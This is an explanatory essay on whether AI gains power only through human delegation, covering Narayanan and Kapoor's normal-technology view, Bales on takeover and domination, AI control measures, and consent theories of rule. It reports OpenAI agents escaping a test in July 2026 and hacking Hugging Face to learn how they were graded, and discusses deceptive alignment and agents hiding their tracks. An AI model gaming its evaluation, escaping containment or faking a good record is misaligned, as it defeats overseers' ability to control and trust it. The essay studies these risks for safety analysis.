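# AI capability and AI power over the world: does power come only from what humans delegate?

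## What is the difference between being capable and having power?

Debates about the risks of artificial intelligence depend on a distinction between capability and power that everyday speech tends to blur. A system's *capability* is what it can do when someone gives it a task and the means to carry it out. Its *power* is its ability to change its environment, as defined in "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that people can build very capable systems and still withhold power from them. Their opponents expect capable systems to gain power whether or not anyone means to grant it.

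Equally capable copies of a language model can have very different amounts of power. Suppose a small company uses the same model in four jobs. In the first, it answers an accounts clerk's questions in a chat window. In the second, it drafts emails to suppliers, which the clerk edits and sends, or deletes. In the third, it has its own login to the company mailbox and sends emails itself. In the fourth, it holds the credentials to the company's bank account and pays invoices as they come in.

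The four copies are identical, so they would score about the same on a test of arithmetic or contract law, but their mistakes have very different results. A wrong account number in the chat window does nothing until the clerk believes it, while the same mistake by the banking copy loses the money. Nobody retrained the model between jobs, so the difference comes from the company's staff, who decided what to connect each copy to and when it had to ask for permission.

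### The basic terms

An *affordance* is a means of acting that someone has connected a system to, such as a mailbox, a web browser, a payment card, or a place to run code. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) groups affordances with permissions and deployment context as factors outside the system, and separates them from the factors inside it, its capabilities and propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways). The playbook argues for working on the outside factors on practical grounds, since experts disagree about what future models will be able or inclined to do, but a company can check which accounts its software can log in to.

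*Autonomy* is the degree to which a system acts without a person's involvement. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, takes this sense from Feng and colleagues, who treat autonomy as something a designer can set independently of capability. The company could make its emailing copy ask before every message or before none without changing the underlying model. The compendium also notes that most existing evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which is one reason people keep confusing the two.

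Engineers who write access rules for AI systems often divide autonomy into levels. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses five, from lowest to highest: observing only, analysing and proposing, acting after a person approves, acting alone within set limits, and passing limited authority on to other agents. The chat window and the drafting program are both at the second level. The emailing copy could be at the third or fourth, depending on a single setting. The paper treats these levels as separate from permission to take part in an action at all, and presents them as one possible scheme.

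*Delegation* means giving another party a task, the access it needs, or the right to decide on one's behalf. The person or organisation that delegates is the *principal*. *Authority* is the recognised right to decide, and it comes from a role, not from skill. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes authority as the institutional side of agency and gives the example of a police officer's authority to make arrests. A strong passer-by might be just as able to hold a thief but would lack the officer's authority. Economists further divide authority into the formal right to decide and real control over the outcome.

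Companies have long distinguished what employees are able to do from what they are allowed to do. A junior accountant may be able to approve a large payment but still need a manager's signature. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to AI at ExxonMobil, where they work. They rate each system on two five-level scales, one for what it can technically do and one for what the company lets it do. The capability rating limits how high the permission rating can go. Within that limit, reviewers choose a level by asking how much damage an error could do, whether anyone could undo it, and who would answer for it. For example, a programmer can easily restore the old version of code that an agent has changed, but the effects of an agent's commands to a chemical plant are harder to reverse.

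The framework's five permitted levels are informally named for the human role: hands on, instructions on, eyes on, mind on, mind off. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay within the lowest three. They describe a working data-engineering agent that rated high on capability but that the company deliberately kept at a lower level of autonomy. This is one firm's account of its own rules, and an oil company has more reason than most to be careful, but it shows that an organisation can choose to limit a capable system's autonomy.

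Unlike this section, Zheng and colleagues count the ability to call tools as part of an agent's capability, so they might rate the chat window, as an assembled product, below the banking agent. We defined capability as what the model could do if someone supplied the means, and by that definition the four copies are equally capable.

### Access, permission and influence

Three more terms describe how a system can affect things. *Access* is what it can reach. *Permission* is what it may do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines permissions as authorisations to take specific actions, such as running code, starting financial transactions or opening accounts online. *Influence* is what people do because of the system. The three roughly match in a well-run office, but they can differ.

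Suppose the finance director tells the banking copy to pay only invoices under €500, but the password she gives it opens the whole account. The copy has access to the payroll money without permission to touch it, and the limit holds only as long as the software follows the instruction. An agent can also have permission without access, as when the director approves a new payment agent on Monday but the bank does not issue its credentials until Friday. One remedy for the first mismatch is to build the limit into the access itself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends permissions that specify operations as well as tools, such as the right to read certain rows of a database but not change them.

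A model can have influence without access or permission. Suppose the clerk asks the model in the chat window whether an odd-looking invoice is genuine, the model answers that it is, and she pays it. The model had no access to the bank and no permission to spend anything, but its answer led to the payment. In Zheng and colleagues' framework, at the level where a system only advises, people still carry out every action, yet bad advice can degrade their decisions. A model can also have access and permission without influence, as when the emailing copy sends two hundred authorised messages and every supplier's spam filter catches them.

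### What an AI agent is in late 2026

The emailing and banking copies are *AI agents*, systems that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. A chatbot replies when someone types a request, whereas an agent works toward a goal by opening files, running other programs and continuing after it checks the results. Kiplinger's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses*, a briefing from the end of November 2026, describes agents that operate a computer through a virtual mouse and keyboard, remember past tasks and run around the clock, while people set the limits and get an alert when a step needs their approval. Writing software is the main use, but the briefing also describes an insurer, Travelers, that handles claims with a voice agent, and a drug maker, Novo Nordisk, that has automated long clinical study reports. Individuals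 can subscribe to always-on assistants, including OpenAI's Dots, at $100 a month and up.

Researchers measure the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines METR's 50% time horizon as the human completion time of software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking it literally because the test had so few very long tasks that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Fithian recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier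 for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title warns that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR's original chart showed task length doubling every four months. It also reports a weakness on the new tasks. When models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

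Results from real work are lower than those from tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, estimates that agents working alone completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring the training of new models to 25% for writing the software that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports, from the same data, 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure.

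Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads company data of this kind as proof that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do, and thinks the gap is widening. He has a good case that the gap is large. OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, whereas six months earlier METR had estimated a 50% success rate on tasks of about twelve hours. The comparison is rough, since the models and tasks differ and OpenAI is evaluating its own agents. Naam's evidence that the gap is widening uses a different measure, the length of tasks at which agents succeed 80% of the time, and even on OpenAI's figures the agents' success rate at least doubled in seven months.

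All these numbers measure capability, which is how a system behaves once a tester or an employer has given it a task and the tools to do it. They can show a company how well an agent might handle its bank account, but not whether the agent should have the password.

### Power to and power over

Arguments about AI often switch between two senses of power, which the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (first a working paper in April 2024). *Power to* is the capacity to take a broad range of actions. *Power over* is the ability to get other people to do things they would not otherwise do. The banking copy's ability to pay invoices is an example of *power to*. If it could hold back wages until the staff did as it asked, it would have *power over* them.

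Bales uses the distinction to show that one argument about AI fails as it stands, because its two premises rely on different senses of power. The argument is that AI systems will gain power, that whenever one party gains power another loses it, and that humans will therefore lose power. The second premise is true of domination, Bales's term for the illegitimate kind of "power over", because nobody can dominate unless someone else is dominated. It is false of "power to". A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer gets rich and can do more than before, and so can the patients. But the usual reason for accepting the first premise concerns "power to". Money, computing resources and technology help with almost any goal, so a system that pursues goals has a motive to collect them.

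Having power over people need not disempower them either. A basketball coach who sets the training and picks the positions has power over the players, who agreed to this and benefit from it. Such power becomes domination when it is illegitimate, for instance because its holder can ignore the interests of the people under it. Some philosophers hold that the ability to dominate already counts as domination, even if the holder never uses it. On that view, some delegations of control would be objectionable before anything had gone wrong. Bales leaves the question open and focuses on domination that is actually exercised.

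He names two further ways in which humans could be worse off. *Incapacitation* is the loss of the ability to build a decent life, for example by finding food and shelter or forming friendships. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's say over the direction of civilisation. Either could result from an AI system's *power to*, without direct coercion. The system might take limited resources or change the surroundings on which people depend, much as someone who poisons a forest changes how people nearby can live. How likely this is depends heavily on the system's goals. A system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, for ever, has a use for the whole economy, whereas one whose goal is good advice on a single share trade within the next minute has little use for most of it.

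An AI system has reason to dominate people only if it can overpower them but still has something to gain from their labour or to fear from their resistance. Bales calls this middle range of ability the Goldilocks zone. Even then, the system may do better by trading than by using force, because people who are attacked fight back, possibly with help from other AI systems. Bales concludes that radical disempowerment follows fairly readily from the strong assumptions of writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but that the case for those assumptions is still speculative. One of the assumptions he lists is that humans will voluntarily hand substantial power to AI systems.

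People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that standard, a company loses control of its finances if the banking copy fails unnoticed for a month and no one on staff remembers how to reconcile the accounts, even though the copy has gained no control.

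In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat capability, autonomy and access as separate conditions for a catastrophe caused by an autonomous system. They deny that delegating decisions permanently disempowers people by itself, since people may keep the right to overrule the system, a replacement for it, and institutions able to change the arrangement. The danger they describe is that these protections decay until none offers a realistic way to take the decisions back.

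### The point in dispute

AI may gain power only when people grant it, or it may gain power as it becomes more capable. If people must grant it, the company's finance director decides how much power an AI gets when she chooses who has the bank password. Better models make handing it over more tempting, but they don't force her to do it. ExxonMobil's deliberately restrained agent fits this view. If power follows capability, she has less control than she seems to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may come under pressure to drop limits on permissions and access when the limits are costly or slow to build, and a director whose competitors have already handed over their passwords may feel she has little choice. The chat window doesn't fit either view neatly, because nobody at the company decided to let it spend money, but the clerk still paid the invoice.

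## Why would a very capable AI not need to control anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the decision rests with the finance director. They make the case in the essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They say they wrote it to state a worldview and not to defend a single proposition, so the argument about power runs through several parts of it. In order, the steps are these:

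1. What matters about AI is its power. Intelligence is the wrong thing to measure.
2. Humans owe their power to knowledge and tools, and hardly at all to recent changes in their biology. AI is one more such tool.
3. AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. They lead to a loss of control only if greater capability gives AI systems more power and that power then escapes human control.
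4. People can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, and they will mostly have good reasons to do so.
5. A system can therefore become extremely capable without controlling anything important.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin by objecting to a familiar chart that ranks animals, humans and future machines on a single line of intelligence. They argue that nobody has a good definition of intelligence across species, let alone a scale for it. People today have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate, so they are already "superintelligent" by their ancestors' standards.

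If tools count as part of human ability, AI should be compared with a person who uses AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help. They think there are rare exceptions where speed decides the outcome, such as chess, where a human partner adds almost nothing to the machine's play. Nuclear reactor control is another such task, for which engineers build narrow automatic tools to handle the fast parts while people stay in charge of the whole.

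This history of tools is weaker evidence about control than it seems. If tools gave humans their power, they could also give an AI agent power, and an agent with a browser, a command line and a bank login already uses tools. The agent's employer still owns those tools and decides who gets them. Whether that lasts depends on how people hand them out, and we can't learn that from comparisons with our ancestors.

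Narayanan and Kapoor argue that capability leads to power and power leads to loss of control, and that breaking either link is enough to prevent the danger. They say people who worry about superintelligence assume a capable enough system will get power somehow, so they rely on *alignment*, which means getting a system to act as its developers or users intend. At the small company, that would mean making the banking copy trustworthy enough to hold the password safely. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit what the password opens. The Indian Express (2026), in *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, described the same division among safety researchers after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July.

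Narayanan and Kapoor distrust alignment as the main defence partly because a model often lacks the information it would need to behave well. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the person asking is a marketer or a fraudster. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training work without that information. They would use the same kind of external defence against a system whose own aims had gone wrong.

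### Why they expect people to hold power back

Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly that organisations give an AI system more responsibility only as it earns their trust, which they call "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology". They apply this to the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment about an AI that wants only to make paperclips and seizes the world's resources to do it. They reply that such a machine would have failed long before anyone gave it a factory. If a robot sent to get paperclips "as quickly as possible" steals them or ignores traffic laws, its owners will shut it down and redesign it.

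As evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor cite their earlier list of about 50 uses of prediction software to make decisions about individuals, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They conclude that when errors have serious consequences, organisations wait a long time before they trust newer techniques.

One of their own cases is less reassuring. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Hospitals started using the tool before it had been shown to work on their own patients, but it could only raise alerts, and doctors still decided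 on treatment.

Earned trust works worst on a system that behaves well because someone is watching. A dishonest employee may handle the petty cash carefully until he gets the keys to the safe. Safety researchers worry about the same pattern in AI, which they call *deceptive alignment*. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they class it as "a mere engineering problem". Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and keep defences outside the model. They may be right, but this is a different argument from one based on earned trust, because a good record on small tasks is no longer enough to justify giving a system more responsibility. People also need a reliable way to catch a system that is faking its record.

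Even an honest record of an AI's behaviour can go out of date overnight. Ethan Zuckerman, who sympathises with the essay, warns in Prospect that the word "normal" implies that AI systems behave in understandable ways, like earlier technologies. His example is xAI's chatbot Grok, which answered most queries with off-topic remarks about South Africa for about 24 hours in May 2025. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions. Thorough tests the week before would have revealed little about how Grok behaved that day.

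Narayanan and Kapoor also expect buyers to reject badly controlled AI because it makes too many errors to be worth having, with regulation covering cases where market pressure isn't enough. They expect people to work at the points between automated tasks, specifying what they want and checking the results. They think companies will always want to save money by removing these people and letting AI run the whole process. But that makes the process harder to understand and correct, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the resulting risks to act as "a natural check against ceding too much control".

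A risk deters people only if they notice it. If a company lets AI agents order supplies, confirm deliveries and pay the invoices with nobody in between, an agent could start confirming deliveries that never arrived, and the person who used to compare the warehouse with the invoices would no longer be there to notice. End-to-end automation can therefore hide errors that would have made the company's finance director more careful. Deterrence should work well where failures are sudden and public, as when a self-driving car crashes, and badly where small losses build up quietly.

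Narayanan and Kapoor think the director has options between trusting the agent completely and approving every payment. They argue that approval of every action rarely lasts, because the reviewer starts approving everything without checking or the firm loses out to a less careful competitor. The options they list include audits, live monitoring, automatic shutdown when something crosses a threshold, and designs that let people undo what a system has done. They also borrow *least privilege* from computer security, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. The company could cap each payment, delay large ones by a day and freeze the account if the daily total jumps. They predict that this kind of work will make up a growing share of human jobs.

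AI could still do a lot of work. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes Narayanan telling Yascha Mounk in an interview that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely enough. He expects people to keep the loosely defined work, including deciding what to do next, because of "unknown unknowns". On this view, the banking copy would probably pay the invoices, and the director would still decide which suppliers to use and what to do when one goes bankrupt.

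### Limits outside the system

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which restated their thesis in a form that depends less on any particular forecast. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, so there are many points at which to intervene. They add that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems", so a system can't escape them by improving its own design. For example, a more capable AI working for a bank would still need a second signature if the bank required one. This is their answer to *recursive self-improvement*, the idea that AI could build better AI in an accelerating loop.

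Capability affects some external limits more than others, but the restatement treats them all alike. Better reasoning does not change a law that requires a human director to sign the accounts. However, a model that is better at finding flaws in software is more likely to get through a software barrier. The argument is therefore stronger for legal and institutional limits than for technical ones.

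In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and its own dynamics. This is a large gap, since the military is perhaps where humans have the strongest motive to hand coercive power to machines. Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for expecting restraint concern organisations that suffer when a product fails. But an army at war may accept frequent errors if its enemy has already automated, and it wants at least some of its systems to have what Bales calls power over people.

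### Earlier versions of the idea

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar proposal in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, the research group around Eliezer Yudkowsky. He contrasted agents with "tool AI". Google Maps, for example, finds a good route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought that far more capable systems could work the same way. His tool AI resembles the copy in the chat window, which never acts. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal also covers agents, because they allow systems to act and put safeguards around them.

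In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services, each doing a bounded task. Together they might do everything people expect of a superintelligence, including developing new services, without any single agent that has long-term goals of its own. In a 2022 essay, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that AI's advantage is greatest on tasks with short horizons and clear feedback. In their view, extra computation helps much less with long-range strategy in a messy world, so people equipped with short-term AI tools could compete with an AI that has long-term plans. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar comparison between AI and humans who use AI.

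In *Better without AI* (2023), David Chapman argued that superintelligence should frighten people only to the extent that it brings power. He pointed out that for most of their history humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees, despite their larger brains. He was still worried, because he thought the AI systems that already choose what people see online were doing serious damage. Someone can therefore agree that the danger comes from power and still conclude that people have handed over too much of it.

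### The replies

The longest direct reply to *AI as Normal Technology* is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which the blogger Scott Alexander wrote for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. He disputes six of the earlier paper's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", and that control without alignment is enough.

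Alexander argues that people evolved on the African savannah with no particular pressure to become good forecasters, so there is no reason to think they are near the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never meant unaided humans, since a modern forecaster has polls, training and software, and may have AI as well. They are right that the savannah is irrelevant. But they declined to answer him point by point, saying that he "mostly talks past us", and on the question that matters most for power, they only restated their position that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

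The two sides also disagree about how fast people are already delegating to AI. Alexander cited a finding that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, but a reader commenting at AI Futures Project pointed out that the survey covered only doctors who already used such models. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Another of Alexander's readers, who still had to sign documents in pen and fax them, made the more useful point that many people use AI, but the number relevant to safety is how many real processes AI agents run, which neither survey measures.

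Self-improvement matters far more to Alexander than to Narayanan and Kapoor, who say external bottlenecks would remain. Yet they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026) kept this condition in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference keynote in July. He called the framework correct "unless/until there's a discontinuity", though he also explained why he isn't very worried about self-improvement. If better design cannot remove the limits that matter, it is unclear why a burst of it would threaten the thesis. They probably think enough capability would overcome some of the external limits.

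According to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, the journalist Derek Thompson agrees that AI is changing the labour market slowly, citing average economic growth and unemployment below 5%, but disagrees about the danger. He argues that AI develops abilities its makers did not foresee, including some useful for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that this justifies "extraordinary" government action such as restrictions on what companies may release.

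Kapoor and Narayanan reply that controlling the release of models would work badly, because AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium for governments to guard and rivals can match leading models within months. They would put the effort into defences across society instead. They also say that their argument about misuse never depended on slow adoption, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

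An attacker doesn't need a reliable system. A fraudster who sends out a thousand agents may not care if nine hundred of them fail, so neither the need for agents to earn trust nor market pressure restrains him. He delegated the task, so in that sense the agents have only the power a human chose to give them, but the people they rob had no part in that choice.

### What the authors changed in 2026

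In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was grading them. Similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had also come to light by September, when Narayanan and Kapoor published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, their most substantial writing on safety since the original essay.

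They admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and testing models. Their restatement a year earlier had risk arriving with deployment, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do so without any customer adopting them. They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking, because its abilities are so uneven.

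They have also become less confident about control. They now write that control of AI agents is "not a solved problem", and that people will keep control of more capable agents only with enough investment in it. They still think that an extra dollar does more good in control than in alignment, and that existing control techniques, which OpenAI had not used, would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how the companies govern themselves.

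They think other parts of the incidents support their view. The agents were bad at covering their tracks, and the public found out and reacted fiercely while the damage was still small. That fits their expectation that trouble will appear gradually and leave time to respond. They leave open whether companies will now change their behaviour, and treat the answer as a test of the framework.

### Could the claim be false?

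Narayanan and Kapoor describe their thesis as a description, a prediction and a prescription, and in 2025 they added that many readers would find it "almost tautological". It defines power as the ability to modify one's environment, and a definition can be more or less useful, but not false. Its claim that humans owe their power to tools is historical and fairly safe. Its claim that loss of control requires machines to gain power is partly a matter of definition, and it does not hold under the broader meaning of control that Chin and colleagues use.

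The argument depends mostly on predictions that organisations will demand proof before promoting an AI, that badly controlled products will sell poorly, and that the dangers of full automation will make people cautious. Any of these could prove wrong. The argument also includes prescriptions, as when Narayanan and Kapoor write that limits "are (and should be)" external. A company that removed its limits would violate a prescription and also weaken the prediction that companies would keep them.

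The shorthand version, that an AI has only the power people choose to delegate, is similarly ambiguous. If "delegate" covers everything people did that let a system act, nothing could refute the claim, since people plugged in every computer and wrote the flawed software through which an agent escaped. But that reading doesn't help the finance director, because the claim would still be true after an agent had emptied the account through a flaw she had never heard of.

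The claim that AI gets power only from what humans delegate is more informative if delegation means that someone with the right to grant access knowingly granted it and can take it back. Under that definition, an agent that uses access nobody approved is a counterexample. A clerk who pays an invoice because of a model's output and a director who relies on AI under pressure from competitors are harder to classify.

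Narayanan and Kapoor claim that people *can* keep power from capable systems and mostly *will*. The Hugging Face attack counts against the claim that people will, since a leading company had the means to contain its agents and didn't use them. It doesn't refute the claim that people can, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that known methods would have worked. Refuting that would require a case where a competent organisation had put those methods in place and its agents still got out.

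## Does power always depend on other people's cooperation?

Political theorists made a version of the delegation argument about kings and dictators centuries before anyone applied it to machines. A ruler has only one body and cannot guard a border or collect taxes alone, so he rules only as long as other people do these things for him. If that is true of rulers, it should be even more true of software, which has no body. But the theory has serious critics, and it assumes that a ruler's helpers are people who could refuse, an assumption that AI may make false.

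### The consent theory of power

In the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1548, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked why whole nations put up with a single tyrant, often a feeble one, who has "nothing more than the power that you confer upon him". The tyrant has only two eyes, so he needs his subjects to spy for him, and he uses their arms to beat them. La Boétie concluded that nobody needs to attack the tyrant, because he will fall if people stop serving him.

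La Boétie explained people's obedience to tyrants mainly by habit. The first generation submits to force, and its children take servitude for the natural state of things. He also said that a few favourites profit from the tyranny, along with hundreds of their dependants, and so on down to thousands. Sometimes people create the tyrant themselves. The citizens of Syracuse gave Dionysius command of their army during a war, and he came home and made himself their master. They had knowingly delegated command of the army, but they could no longer take it back.

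In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the philosopher David Hume gave the argument a more careful form. He argued that the governed always outnumber their governors, so force is on their side, and rulers have only "opinion" to support them. By opinion he meant people's beliefs that the government is useful, that it has a right to rule, and that property belongs to those who hold it. Fear is secondary, because nobody would fear a tyrant who couldn't count on others to carry out his threats. A ruler's own strength is limited, and the rest of his power depends on what people think of him or suppose that others think. Even a sultan who ruled his subjects by force had to win over his own guards. In another essay, Hume observed that the sultan could take any individual's life but could not impose a new tax, whereas the king of France could tax as he pleased but would find it dangerous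 to attack his subjects' lives.

*Reflections on Violence* (Arendt, 1969), later expanded into the book *On Violence*, distinguishes power from violence. Power, in Arendt's sense, arises when people act together, so it always needs many people. Violence relies on instruments and can work without many people up to a point, as when a robber with a gun gets instant obedience. Governments have always had far better weapons than rebels, yet revolutions sometimes succeed, because weapons are useless to a government whose soldiers have stopped obeying. During the Hungarian uprising, the weapons changed hands within hours. Arendt notes that during the 1968 student protests in France, President de Gaulle sought his generals' support and got it by making concessions.

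Arendt held that violence can destroy power but is "utterly incapable of creating it" (quoted in Champlin 2011, *The Weakening of Power Through Violence*). She also held that violence depends on power, but allowed one possible exception. Robot soldiers might let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased, without anyone's support. Such a regime would have no power in Arendt's sense. It would have a great deal under Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, the ability to change one's environment, which covers both violence and what Arendt called power.

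The American scholar Gene Sharp turned these ideas into practical advice for protesters. He traced a ruler's power to six sources: authority, human resources, skills and knowledge, material resources, sanctions, and intangible factors (Brian Martin, *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, 1989). All six depend on the cooperation of subjects, including police, soldiers and officials. Activists often call the institutions that supply this cooperation a regime's "pillars of support" and try to draw people away from them. Sharp's best-known book catalogued 198 methods of nonviolent action, according to Martin's 2017 review, *Gene Sharp, The politics of nonviolent action*.

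### What refusal costs

In practice, withdrawing cooperation is harder than La Boétie implied when he wrote as if people only had to wish for freedom to get it. It is a collective action problem, because a regime falls only if many people refuse to cooperate, but it can punish the early refusers one by one.

Suppose a soldier receives an order to fire on a crowd during a revolt, and his own refusal would hardly affect which side wins. If he refuses and the revolt succeeds, he will be better off than if he had obeyed, by an amount *s*. If he refuses and it fails, he will go to prison and be worse off by an amount *c*. If he thinks the revolt will succeed with probability *p*, refusing is worth it to him only when *p* × *s* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means that *p* must be greater than *c* / (*c* + *s*). If *c* is nine times *s*, he has to be more than 90% sure that the revolt will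 succeed.

Some soldiers would refuse whatever the consequences, and conscience makes many others more willing to. But most have to guess what their comrades will do, and their comrades are guessing too. This is why Hume's point about the supposed opinions of other people matters. A government that almost everyone hates can last for decades if each person believes the others will obey, and it can collapse in a week once enough people see that others won't. Arendt noticed that regimes with no real support sometimes survive because nobody tests them.

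It's also odd to describe a frightened soldier as consenting. Sharp counted passive acquiescence as consent and listed fear of punishment among the reasons people obey. *Power in Nonviolence Theory*, an entry in The Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace, explains that in his view fear produces the obedience, because punishment alone cannot make an unafraid person comply. That is a reasonable account of obedience, but it uses "consent" as loosely as the loosest reading of the delegation argument uses "delegate", and it doesn't show what the soldier's chances would be if he disobeyed.

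Martin sympathises with Sharp but thinks Sharp's theory works best against an obvious oppressor. In a bureaucracy, nearly everyone has both a boss and subordinates, so dividing people into rulers and subjects explains little. Factory workers could in principle walk out and produce elsewhere, but the police would evict them if they moved onto someone else's land, and their old employer could easily replace them. Pay, status, gender and ethnicity divide the workers, and many of them benefit from the system that exploits them. Martin also criticises Sharp for neglecting technology, since a community that can feed and shelter itself can hold out much longer than one that depends on distant suppliers.

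Martin nevertheless prefers Sharp's theory to more sophisticated ones for activists, because it is simple enough to use and experienced organisers usually know the local complications already. His most important point for AI is that a strike works only if the employer can't replace the strikers.

### How often does withdrawing cooperation work?

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tried to measure this in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They collected 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, each with at least 1,000 participants and a major aim such as removing a government, expelling an occupier or seceding. They classed each campaign as mainly violent or nonviolent, and counted it as a success if it achieved its stated goal within about a year of its peak. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

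Chenoweth and Stephan attributed the greater success of nonviolent campaigns to higher participation. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 members, roughly four times as many as the average violent one. A campaign that large includes relatives and neighbours of the people who keep the regime running, which makes the police and army more likely to change sides. Chenoweth tells of a Serbian policeman who ignored an order to shoot at demonstrators in 2000 because he thought his children might be among them.

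The comparison leaves out movements that governments crushed before they reached 1,000 people, and organisers may choose nonviolence where the government is already weak. Success also means only that the campaign got what it demanded. Chenoweth and Stephan count the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79 as a nonviolent success, and Martin agrees that its methods were largely nonviolent. But the new rulers quickly built a system of centralised repression, partly because they could take over the Shah's bureaucracy and army, whose members had shifted their cooperation from him to the new rulers.

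Nonviolent resistance has since become less effective. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, compared with 65% in the 1990s. Violent campaigns did worse, at about 8%. Chenoweth attributes the decline partly to better-prepared governments and smaller campaigns. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3%. Recent movements have also relied more on marches and less on strikes. That fits Sharp's theory, because a march shows discontent without depriving the government of anything it needs.

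The study therefore supports a weaker claim than La Boétie's. Rulers depend on cooperation, and large numbers of people can sometimes withdraw it, but even in the more successful decades many large, organised movements failed.

### Power that nobody resists

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their will within a social relationship despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Consent theorists hold that power rests on other people's cooperation, but by Weber's definition a ruler would be just as powerful with obedient robots as with loyal guards.

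Weber also distinguished the formal right to give a command from the probability that people will obey it. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, applies this distinction to companies that use AI agents. He argues that office politics continue in these companies, with the advantage going to whoever sets the agents' goals and permissions. In the small company from earlier, the finance director has the right to decide which invoices to pay, but a contractor who writes the banking copy's instructions may decide in practice. Shariff proposes a way to measure the gap between authority on paper and authority in practice, but he has not yet tested it.

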